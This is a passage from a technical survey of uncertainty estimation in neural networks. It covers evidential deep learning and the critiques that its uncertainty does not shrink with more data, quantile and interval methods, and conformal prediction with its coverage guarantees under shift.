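Second-order methods add an output for the missing information. In classification, the network outputs the parameters α_1, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over vectors π of class probabilities. Its density is proportional to Π_k π_k^(α_k − 1). With S = Σ_k α_k, the mean and variance of each class probability are

E[π_k] = α_k / S,
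Var[π_k] = (α_k / S)(1 − α_k / S) / (S + 1).

The ratios between the parameters determine the predicted probabilities, and S determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around them.

The parameters behave like counts. If we start from (1, 1), where every probability of "cat" is equally plausible, and then see four cats and four dogs, Bayes' rule gives (5, 5). If we see 49 of each instead, it gives (50, 50). Both predict 0.5, but the standard deviation of the cat probability falls from 0.15 to 0.05. An evidential network outputs parameters of this kind directly, without counting examples.

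Sensoy and colleagues introduced the approach in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class and sets α_k = 1 + e_k. The uncertainty score, or vacuity, is K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, give the loss as

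E‖y − π‖² + λ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

Here y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the expectation is over π drawn from Dir(α), and α̃ is α with the true class's parameter reset to 1. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the left term equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variances of the π_k. Since the variances shrink as S grows, this term favors more evidence. The KL term pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero.

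### Prior and posterior networks

That loss still involves only training inputs. Malinin and Gales (2018) addressed this with prior networks, which add OOD examples to the training. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, write the method's objective in terms of two targets. For an OOD example, every parameter of the target is 1. For a familiar input, the target adds a large constant c to the true class's parameter. If c = 100 and the label is "cat", the first of three classes, the target is (101, 1, 1). Training minimizes the KL divergence between the output and the target.

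The direction of the divergence matters for ambiguous inputs. If people label a kind of picture "cat" half the time in a two-class problem, the targets alternate between (101, 1) and (1, 101). The 2018 version minimizes KL(target ‖ output), and the best single Dirichlet is then about (0.2, 0.2). Its parameters sum to less than the total of 2 meant for OOD inputs, so a familiar but ambiguous picture appears further out of distribution than an actual OOD input. Malinin and Gales reversed the divergence in 2019, which gives (51, 51) and represents high confidence that the two classes are equally likely.

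Prior networks depend on the choice of OOD examples, and Amini and colleagues point out that choosing a reasonable set in advance is hard in most applications. Training does not constrain the prediction for an input at D that resembles none of the chosen examples. Shen and colleagues also found that the method's performance was sensitive to the network architecture.

Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, use a density model instead of OOD examples:

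α_k(x) = 1 + N_k · p(z | k).

N_k is the number of training examples in class k, z is the network's internal representation of x, and p(z | k) is the density of class k at z. The densities come from normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose output density is easy to compute. A density must integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, which gives some reason to expect little evidence far from the data. The loss is the average of −log π_y minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet.

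### Evidential regression

Amini and colleagues extended the idea to regression. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β),
μ | σ² ~ N(γ, σ²/ν).

This is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) also lists a version built on the normal-Wishart distribution. The prediction and the two uncertainties, both expressed as variances, are

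prediction = E[μ] = γ,
aleatoric = E[σ²] = β / (α − 1),
epistemic = Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1)).

The parameter ν acts as the number of imaginary observations used to estimate the mean, so the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν, just as the average of n measurements has variance σ²/n.

Averaging over every possible μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for y, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. It has 2α degrees of freedom, center γ and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). The loss for one example is

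−log St(y) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α).

The added penalty is large when the prediction is wrong and the evidence is high. Its weighting of the evidence is debatable, because α corresponds to 2α imaginary observations of the variance. Meinert and Lavin argued in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) that ν + 2α would be better motivated.

In a demonstration, Amini and colleagues trained a network on noisy points from the curve y = x³ between −4 and 4. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low in that range and grew outside it, even though the training data included no OOD examples. On nine standard regression datasets, the method matched or beat dropout and ensembles in log likelihood.

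### What labels can teach

Evidential methods have been criticized because they must learn a distribution over class probabilities, called a second-order distribution, from labels alone. Each label is one draw from the class probabilities at x, and no training example comes with a correct second-order distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2023 that existing losses for second-order distributions are not proper scoring rules, so predicting the correct one does not reliably give the best expected score.

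*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without regularization, some losses cannot distinguish total ignorance from near certainty about the class probabilities. These losses score only the Dirichlet's mean, α_k/S, so the parameters (1, 1), (10, 10) and (1,000, 1,000) all get the same score.

Other losses, including Sensoy and colleagues' squared error, score every possible π and then average the scores. For a convex loss, that average is never lower than the score of the average prediction, so a Dirichlet concentrated at a single point does at least as well as a spread-out one with the same mean. The loss is therefore minimized by reporting no epistemic uncertainty, even with only a hundred training examples.

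Regularization prevents this collapse, and Jürgens and colleagues describe its effect as an "uncertainty budget". λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points, and the network can only distribute that total among those points.

The test took the correct amount of uncertainty to be the spread of predictions from an ordinary network retrained many times on fresh datasets of the same size. In a two-class simulation with 100 to 1,000 training points, the evidential bands differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not change this pattern much. When the loss was computed on the averaged prediction, repeated runs on identical data could also give very different bands.

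The reference distribution is open to dispute because it depends on the architecture and optimizer, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the ground truth. Their theorem about regularized losses is also fairly weak, since it proves only that for any source of data some value of λ gives the wrong distribution at some input. This leaves open whether a well-chosen value could come close. The results for unregularized losses do not depend on the reference distribution.

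### A regularization setting in place of a sample size

Shen and colleagues give a sharper result for regularized losses. They first show that several objectives with different motivations are equivalent. Prior networks with the reversed divergence, posterior networks and belief matching all minimize the divergence from the output to a target Dir(α₀ + c·e_y). Here α₀ is the prior (usually all ones), e_y is 1 for the observed class and 0 elsewhere, and c = 1/λ.

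Averaging over the labels that occur at x gives the optimum. The logarithm of the target density is, up to a constant,

Σ_k (α₀,k + c·e_y,k − 1) log π_k.

Let η(x) be the true class probabilities. Averaging over labels replaces e_y with η(x), and the result is again the logarithm of a Dirichlet density. This is the categorical case of their Theorem 5.1: given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training leads to

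Dir(α₀ + η(x)/λ).

The number of training examples does not appear, whereas the Bayesian posterior after observing n labels at x, in proportions η̂, is Dir(α₀ + n·η̂). The table compares the two for an input whose label is "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, assuming the observed labels split in exactly that proportion.

| Labels seen at the input | Bayesian count | Evidential optimum, λ = 0.1 | Evidential optimum, λ = 0.01 |
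|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (9, 3) | (9, 3) | (81, 21) |
| 100 | (81, 21) | (9, 3) | (81, 21) |
| 10,000 | (8,001, 2,001) | (9, 3) | (81, 21) |

The standard deviation of the cat probability falls from 0.12 to 0.04 to 0.004 down the Bayesian column. In the evidential columns it stays constant at a value set by λ. Choosing λ = 0.01 amounts to assuming 100 observations for every familiar input.

The aleatoric estimate also depends on λ, although it should be a property of the data. If an input is always "cat", the true noise is zero. The optimum is (11, 1) for λ = 0.1 and (101, 1) for λ = 0.01. The aleatoric estimate, which is the average entropy under the optimal distribution, is 0.36 bits in the first case and 0.07 bits in the second.

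Experiments are consistent with the theorem. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential classifiers on increasing amounts of data, test accuracy rose while average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Bengs and colleagues had reported in 2022 that this uncertainty does not vanish with infinite data. Shen and colleagues say that the earlier proofs contain an error about the entropy of a point distribution, but they reach a similar conclusion through their own argument.

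The optimal evidence in posterior networks doesn't grow with the dataset, even though their formula includes the class counts N_k. As the counts rise, the network can reach the same optimum by spreading its features over a larger volume, which lowers the density. Shen and colleagues analyze a version of Sensoy and colleagues' loss that penalizes evidence for every class, while the version above doesn't penalize evidence for the true class. The difference changes the optimum but doesn't make it depend on the sample size. With plentiful data, the average loss at x depends only on η(x) and λ, so the best output can depend only on them as well.

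The argument also has a finite-data version. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) proves that a network flexible enough to fit every training label exactly has the same vacuity at every training point, and that λ determines this vacuity.

### The same problem in regression

In evidential regression, the network has four outputs, but the likelihood depends on them only through the three parameters of a Student-t distribution. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that different sets of outputs can therefore fit the data equally well. With α = 3, every row below gives a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.

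| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.36 |

The total is always 1.5, and the data don't determine how to divide it. The penalty favors a lower ν, because 2ν + α falls as ν falls. Minimizing the penalty fully would drive ν to zero and label all the variance epistemic, even at A with unlimited data.

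In practice, training ends before this happens. Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 networks and tracked ν during training. Large errors reduce ν quickly, and it falls more slowly as the fit improves, so its final value mostly reflects how large the errors were in the first few epochs. They conclude that the epistemic output is a proxy for how fast the network learned each region, and that only its relative differences are meaningful.

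The noise estimate is also inaccurate. The data had noise of standard deviation 3 everywhere, but the aleatoric output peaked at roughly 0.7. The scale of the Student-t was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues recommend reporting it as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. In the table above, this gives the correct aleatoric value of 1 in every row, but the epistemic value is still undetermined and ranges from 0.71 to 3.2.

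Amini and colleagues' benchmark uses log likelihood to score the Student-t distribution, so every row of the table would get the same score. Their good results are evidence that the predicted distribution fits the data, but they don't test the division of uncertainty into noise and ignorance.

### Replies to the critique

One reply is that many uses, such as flagging OOD inputs, need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains why evidential methods perform well on such tasks.

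Shen and colleagues compare the methods to energy-based OOD detectors, which train a classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated scores is large on familiar data and small elsewhere. In a Dirichlet network, S corresponds to that sum. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved OOD detection, although it raises the implied number of observations per input from 10 to 10,000. This makes sense if λ is a detector setting, but not if it represents how much evidence the network has.

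The ranking defense also has a gap, because the theorem applies only to inputs that the training data cover. Without OOD examples or a density model, no term in the loss makes S fall at D, so good detection is a pattern seen in experiments that has to be checked for each kind of input.

**Distillation** addresses the sample-size objection most directly. It trains several networks, then trains a single network to output a Dirichlet that fits their predictions. As the dataset grows and the original networks' predictions converge, the target Dirichlet narrows. Shen and colleagues tested this with ordinary ensembles and with networks trained on random subsets of the data. Both versions did better than the standard evidential methods at OOD detection and error detection, especially on CIFAR-100. However, the method requires training all the original networks, and the single network inherits any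 error they share.

**Density-informed pseudo-counts**, the proposal of Carlotti and colleagues, meet the same objection without an ensemble. They set

α(x) = α₀ + n · d(x) · p̂(x),

where n is the number of training examples, d(x) is an estimate of the density of inputs at x, and p̂(x) holds the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. Evidence now grows with the dataset and vanishes far from it. If both estimates converge to the truth, the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities wherever there are data.

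The count still depends on an arbitrary scale. The expected number of examples near x is n times the density times the volume of the neighborhood, and the formula in effect sets that volume to one. Measuring the same features in different units would therefore change the evidence, although Carlotti and colleagues report that their results were robust to a scale factor on the density.

In their ablation on CIFAR-10, removing n left the AUROC for detecting SVHN digits at 0.969, while removing the density reduced it to 0.501, which is chance. The detection therefore comes entirely from the density, a similarity-based score. Removing n did worsen the predicted probabilities on familiar images, raising the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.765.

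**The flexible Dirichlet** can express distribution shapes that a single Dirichlet cannot. Yoon and Kim use a mixture, Σ_k p_k Dir(α + τ·e_k), and the network outputs the weights p_k and the distance τ as well as α. For a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the predicted distribution had a peak near each class, while the standard method put a single overconfident peak on one of them.

Two peaks may not be the right prediction. If people label such digits 7 half the time, a network with enough training data should predict one narrow peak at a probability of 0.5. Two peaks mean that the digit is certainly one or the other, but the network hasn't learned which.

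Yoon and Kim address the sample-size objection with an experiment. Their method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while two other evidential methods showed no consistent trend. They do not prove that the estimate must fall, and they acknowledge that the method still relies on external regularization. Their loss keeps the expected squared error, which favors a concentrated distribution at any sample size, so the decline may partly reflect an easier fit.

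**Variational and generalized Bayesian derivations** give a theoretical basis for losses that critics call ad hoc. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the standard loss from a version of Bayes' rule in which each label counts as 1/λ observations instead of one. They interpret the resulting uncertainty as "distributional uncertainty", separate from uncertainty about the weights, and accept that it does not go to zero with infinite data. The derivation makes explicit what the network computes, but it does not refute the critics' main result.

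Tang and colleagues also start from variational inference, and use it to fix a fault in the original loss. That loss never penalizes evidence for the true class, so a network can increase this evidence without limit and may then assign very large amounts of evidence to random noise. Their version penalizes evidence for all classes and adds an output layer that caps it. This resolves the objection about runaway evidence, but the sample-size objection still applies because the loss for each example still depends only on the label and a fixed weight.

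Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, address a problem with training evidential networks. When a network outputs zero evidence for every class, the gradient of the loss vanishes, so the network learns nothing from that example. They report that an evidential network with ReLU outputs reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below a standard softmax network. Adding a term that encourages evidence for the correct class restores the gradient, which makes the networks more accurate but doesn't change what their uncertainty means.

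### What the family reports at A to D

With plentiful data at A, B and C and successful training, the regression methods report roughly the following.

| Input | Gaussian output | Two-component mixture | Evidential regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | standard deviation 1 | standard deviation 1 | scale about 1, with an arbitrary epistemic share |
| B | standard deviation 3 | standard deviation 3 | scale about 3, probably with more epistemic variance than A |
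| C | one peak at 0, standard deviation 5 | peaks near −5 and +5 | one peak at 0, probably with high epistemic variance |
| D | depends on how the network extrapolates | depends on how the network extrapolates | often high epistemic variance in tests, without a guarantee |

The evidential entries for B and C follow from how ν behaves. Errors stay large in noisy regions and push ν down, so noise raises the epistemic estimate even where data are plentiful. Meinert and colleagues propose dividing the error in the penalty by the Student-t scale, which removed more of this effect in a test with uneven noise.

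A Dirichlet classifier that reached the optimum Shen and colleagues derive would do better on this point, because S would be the same for clear and ambiguous familiar inputs. Trained networks can fail to reach it. When Yoon and Kim trained a standard evidential classifier on clear and ambiguous digits, its epistemic uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped substantially with its epistemic uncertainty for pictures of clothing, which it had never seen.

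## Interval methods and guaranteed coverage

An interval method outputs a range that should contain the answer with a stated frequency, and anyone with fresh data can check that frequency by counting. This is a smaller task than that of an evidential network, which has to output a distribution that its labels only partly determine. Some interval methods train a network to output the range directly. Conformal prediction adjusts the range after training, using held-out cases, which makes a guarantee possible.

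### Quantile regression

The τ quantile of the answer at x is the value that the answer falls below with probability τ. A range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile therefore contains the answer 90% of the time. Quantile regression trains a network to output these two values using the pinball loss, which for an answer y and an output q equals

τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

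Raising q slightly lowers the loss at a rate of τ for each answer above q and raises it at a rate of 1 − τ for each answer below q. These changes cancel when a share τ of the answers lies below q, so the average loss is lowest at the τ quantile, whatever the shape of the noise. With enough data, the ranges would be the mean ± 1.6 at A and ± 4.9 at B.

The loss doesn't guarantee coverage on new cases. It falls to zero when both outputs equal the training answer, so a network flexible enough to fit every training example exactly can end up with ranges of zero width. Early stopping and weight decay counteract this, but coverage then depends on their settings. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) found that quantile networks with a 90% target covered 88.5% of answers on average across 11 datasets. They also cite earlier experiments in which coverage ranged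 from the 95% target to well below 50%, depending on the settings. For some models, the estimated quantiles provably converge to the true ones as the data grow, but only under regularity conditions, and this doesn't guarantee coverage for a finite dataset.

### Learning the bounds directly

Lower upper bound estimation (LUBE) also uses a network with two outputs, but its loss measures the quality of the range as a whole. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*, introduced a loss that combines the width of the ranges with the share of training answers inside them. A small shift of a bound usually moves no answer in or out, so the gradient of that share is almost always zero. Khosravi and colleagues therefore replaced gradients with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts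 a worse solution so that it can escape a poor region.

The quality-driven loss that Pearce and colleagues proposed in 2018 makes the idea usable with ordinary training. For a 90% target, it has roughly the form

average width + λ · max(0, 0.90 − coverage)²,

where a smooth function replaces the count of covered answers. The average width includes only ranges that contain their answer, so the network gains nothing by narrowing a range that already misses.

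Neither method assumes a shape for the noise, but both assume that coverage on the training data carries over to new data. They also target only overall coverage, which encourages ranges that are too narrow for noisy inputs. Suppose that half the inputs are like A and half like B. The narrowest ranges with 90% coverage overall are ± 2.04 at A and ± 4.22 at B, which cover 96% of answers at A and 84% at B. Their average half-width is 3.13, compared with 3.29 for ranges that cover 90% at both. Widening a range captures fewer extra answers per unit of width at B than at A, so a loss that trades width against overall coverage leads to higher coverage at A.

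### Networks with ranges for weights

In *Interval Neural Networks*, Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020) replace each weight of a trained network with a range that contains it. A weight of 1 might become the range from 0.9 to 1.2, so an input of 2 contributes between 1.8 and 2.4. Interval arithmetic carries the lower and upper limits through every layer, and the final range always contains the original network's prediction. Training adjusts the limits of the weight ranges to reduce a loss. For each example, the loss is the squared distance by which the correct answer falls outside the output range, plus β times the width of that range.

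The loss leads to a coverage bound. Raising the upper limit slightly adds β per unit to the loss and subtracts twice the average overshoot, the average distance by which answers exceed the limit. These effects balance at the optimum, so the average overshoot is β/2 above the range and β/2 below it, or β in total. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average β exceeds λβ at most a fraction 1/λ of the time. If the user widens each range by λβ on both sides, the ranges therefore contain at least a fraction 1 − 1/λ of the answers.

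This bound is loose. A 90% guarantee needs λ = 10. With β close to the original network's average absolute error, as Oala and colleagues recommend, the guaranteed range extends about ten average errors beyond the learned range in both directions. In a test on recovering blurred signals, the learned ranges contained 89% of the true values without the extra width, but nobody had chosen that figure in advance.

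The ranges do help predict the direction of the error. If the original prediction lies near the top of its range, the answer is more likely to be below that prediction than above it. In the same test, this rule predicted the direction 12 to 25 percentage points better than chance.

Oala and colleagues consider conformal prediction of limited use because its exchangeability assumption rarely holds in practice. Their own bound has the same weakness, since it applies only to the distribution of the training data, and they say the training set must represent the true distribution well enough.

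### Split conformal prediction

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, traces conformal prediction to work from 1999 and its faster "inductive" version to 2002. The inductive version, now usually called split conformal prediction, works with any trained network. The user chooses ε, the share of misses they will accept, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage.

1. Set aside n labelled examples as a calibration set, and train the network on the rest.
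2. Compute the absolute error on each calibration example.
3. Sort the errors, and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
4. For a new input, output the prediction ± q.

The proof uses only the rank of the new case's error, which is still unknown, when it is added to the n calibration errors. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε and at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1). The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or the shape of the noise. A poor network has larger errors, which make q larger.

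With 19 calibration errors and a 90% target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.3, every range is the prediction ± 2.3, and the probability of coverage is exactly 18/20. A finite range at a 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases.

The probability of 18/20 averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A user has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives a q that is too small for all later predictions. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of the coverage for a fixed calibration set, a result due to Vovk:

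coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)ε rounded down.

With 19 calibration errors, the true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.065. About one calibration set in twelve of this size gives a true coverage below 80%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

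A user who needs protection against an unlucky calibration set can set the target coverage above the level they need. Vovk proves that, with n calibration cases and a target miss rate of ε, the true miss rate stays below ε + √(−ln δ / 2n) for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. With 999 cases, a 94% coverage target is enough to ensure that at least 95% of calibration sets give a true coverage of 90% or more.

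### Widths that vary with the input

Plain split conformal prediction gives every input the same width. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), the method of Romano and colleagues, starts from learned quantiles instead. If the network's outputs are l(x) and u(x), the score of a calibration case is

max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is the distance from the answer to the range if the answer lies outside, and is negative if the answer lies inside. The k-th smallest score, q, corrects every new range to [l(x) − q, u(x) + q]. A negative q narrows ranges that were too wide. The rank argument applies unchanged because it works for any score that treats the calibration and new cases alike.

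Romano and colleagues compared several methods on 11 datasets, with 20 random splits of each. The conformal methods used half of their training data for calibration. The table gives the results for neural networks with a 90% coverage target. Interval lengths are in units of the average absolute value of the answers.

| Method | Average length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
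| Conformal, scaled by predicted error size | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile regression without calibration | 1.49 | 88.51% |

CQR produced shorter intervals than uncalibrated quantile regression even though its network trained on half as much data. One likely reason is that the calibration step could shorten intervals that were too wide. Another is that Romano and colleagues tuned CQR's quantile levels by cross-validation but kept the uncalibrated network's at 5% and 95%.

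The scaled method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, and divides each calibration error by that prediction. The second model learns from errors on the training data, which are close to zero if the first model has overfitted. Romano and colleagues give this as the main reason for the method's longer ranges.

Scaling can still be the better correction. Suppose a network's intervals are ± 1.2 at input A and ± 3.6 at input B, both too narrow by the same factor. Multiplying both half-widths by 1.37 gives 90% coverage at each input. CQR adds the same amount, about 0.74, to both half-widths, which gives 95% coverage at A and 85% at B.

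### Sets of classes

For classification, the simplest score is one minus the probability that the network gives to the true class. The prediction set then contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8 and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, the set contains the two classes above 0.2. With the same q, if ten classes have a probability of 0.1 each, the set is empty, so an empty set can mean that the network is extremely uncertain.

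Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. The adaptive version sorts the classes from most to least probable and uses the sum of the probabilities down to and including the true class as the score. At prediction time, it adds classes to the set in the same order until their probabilities sum to at least q. With q = 0.95, the example above needs three classes, because the top two add up to only 0.9.

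### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average across inputs, so high coverage on some inputs can offset low coverage on others. With equal shares of A and B, accurate means and a large calibration set, it produces the constant range of about ± 3.84 from the earlier example. The procedure has worked as intended, but someone who works only with inputs like B gets twice the stated miss rate.

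Vovk makes the same point with a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, so its 5% overall error rate describes neither group. Coverage of 90% at every x would be better, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. Vovk proved a version of this, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). In regression with a continuous input, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at almost every x for every data distribution must output a range of infinite length with probability at least 90%. In classification, such a method must include each class in its set with probability at least 90%, so with ten classes its sets contain at least nine on average.

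The proof compares two possible worlds:

- Take a neighborhood of x so small that the training set will almost certainly contain no example from it.
- Imagine a second world that is identical outside the neighborhood, but where the answers inside it are spread over an enormous range.
- The training data look the same in both worlds, so the method's output at x must be almost the same too.
- To cover the answers in the second world, the range must be enormous, and so it is also enormous in the first.

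D has a large region without data, whereas with continuous inputs there is a tiny one around every point. Prediction normally depends on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar answers, but a guarantee that holds for every distribution cannot depend on this.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker requirement would be easier to meet. They required 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group of 10%, that group has a miss rate of at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give ranges that are essentially shorter, on average, than those from this kind of solution.

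How much this widens the ranges depends on the noise and the size of the smallest group. With the same Gaussian noise everywhere, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges, which may be acceptable. Protecting every group that makes up 0.1% of cases requires 99.995% coverage, which makes the ranges about twice as wide as 95% ranges. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 19,999 calibration cases to produce finite ranges.

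A guarantee for groups chosen in advance is much easier to obtain. Vovk's version calibrates each group using only calibration cases from that group. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the proof, which is the same rank argument with the number of cases in the group in place of n. If A and B are separate groups, their ranges become ± 1.6 and ± 4.9, with 90% coverage in each. The groups can also be the true classes, so a spam filter can have different error rates for spam and legitimate mail.

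Each group needs its own calibration cases, so finer groups give less stable coverage. At a 90% target, any group with fewer than nine cases gets an infinite range. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into small cells and guarantee coverage in each one. Under smoothness conditions on the data, their ranges approach the target coverage at every input as the dataset grows.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) applies grouping to systems with several sensors, any of which may fail. Each combination of working sensors forms a group, which makes 15 groups for four sensors. Moayedikia reports that the method kept its target coverage in every group, while a single calibration for all combinations left a gap in coverage between complete and incomplete inputs.

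Users can measure how uneven the coverage is. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping test cases by the size of their prediction sets and reporting the lowest coverage among the groups. This would not reveal uneven coverage when every range has the same width, so they also suggest checking coverage by features such as age.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The rank argument fails when the new case differs systematically from the calibration cases. This happens when equipment ages, when a model is used at another hospital, or when an attacker alters the inputs. Selecting cases by their predictions can also cause this. An engineer who searches for the highest predicted strength will tend to find designs whose strength the network overestimates, and these are not exchangeable with a random sample of past designs.

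**Weighted conformal prediction**, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of answers at each input stays the same. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, describe how it weights each calibration case by

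w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in calibration).

It then takes a weighted percentile of the errors. For a new input x, the error on calibration case i gets a share of w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)). The remaining share, w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)), goes to an infinite error, because the error on x is unknown.

If the calibration set has equal numbers of A and B but 90% of the inputs in use are like B, the unweighted range of ± 3.84 covers only 82% of answers in use. Weighting A by 0.2 and B by 1.8 widens the range to about ± 4.8, which restores 90% coverage overall.

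The range becomes infinite, which amounts to abstaining, if the new input's share of the total weight exceeds ε. With 19 calibration cases of weight 1 and a 90% target, this happens for any input with a weight above 2.1. Lawal and colleagues found that under severe shift, a weighted version of CQR abstained on 85% of inputs on average. Users also have to estimate the weights, often with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. The weights can't correct for a change in the answers themselves, such as an engine developing a new kind of fault.

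**Bounds on lost coverage** require less knowledge of the change. *The* main result of *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Barber and colleagues, allows any fixed weights w_i between 0 and 1, and proves

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ_i w̃_i · d(R(Z), R(Z^i)),

where w̃_i = w_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j). Z is the whole dataset including the new case, Z^i is the same dataset with the new case and case i swapped, and R(·) is the list of errors. The distance d is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing and the loss is zero. The bound depends on the errors and not on the raw data, so a change in the inputs that leaves the errors alone costs no coverage.

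Suppose a process drifts over time, so that swapping the new case with one from k steps ago gives a distance of 0.001k. With 100 calibration cases and equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 5.0 percentage points. If the weights shrink by 5% for each step into the past, the bound falls to 1.8 points, but fewer cases effectively determine the percentile.

The distances are usually unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes total variation as impractical to estimate without the densities, and proposes other ways to bound the loss of coverage using unlabelled data from the new conditions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, so the bounds are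 generally tighter. It also suits the problem because coverage depends only on whether an error falls below a threshold.

**Adaptive conformal inference**, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, applies to sequences where the true answer arrives after each prediction. It adjusts the nominal miss rate ε_t at each step:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − m_t),

where m_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the nominal rate and so widens the next range, while a success narrows it slightly. Adding up T steps gives

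average miss rate − ε = (ε_1 − ε_{T+1}) / (γT).

The nominal rate can't go far outside 0 to 1, because a value below 0 gives an infinite range that never misses and a value above 1 gives an empty range that always misses. The right side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, for any sequence. With γ = 0.02 and a starting rate of 0.1, the average miss rate is within 4.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.46 points after 10,000.

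*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the costs of AI agents, gives an example with a 90% coverage target. A fixed threshold calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases when used on long ones, which made it more conservative than necessary. The adaptive method covered 90.0%.

Long-run coverage alone is a weak requirement. A method could meet a 90% target by repeatedly giving nine infinite ranges followed by one empty range. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes later methods with guarantees over shorter stretches of time, including one by Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) whose guarantee holds for all stretches simultaneously. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies the extra error caused by imposing the long-run requirement.

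### Wrapping other methods

Conformal prediction can take its score from any of the other families. If u(x) is a measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble or a predicted standard deviation, the score can be

|y − prediction| / u(x),

and the range is the prediction ± q·u(x). In the earlier example of four predictions, the score is 10 in every case, so calibration with enough such cases would find the missing factor exactly. It can't correct the order of the uncertainties, though. If u(x) is random noise, the ranges still have the right average coverage but their widths are meaningless.

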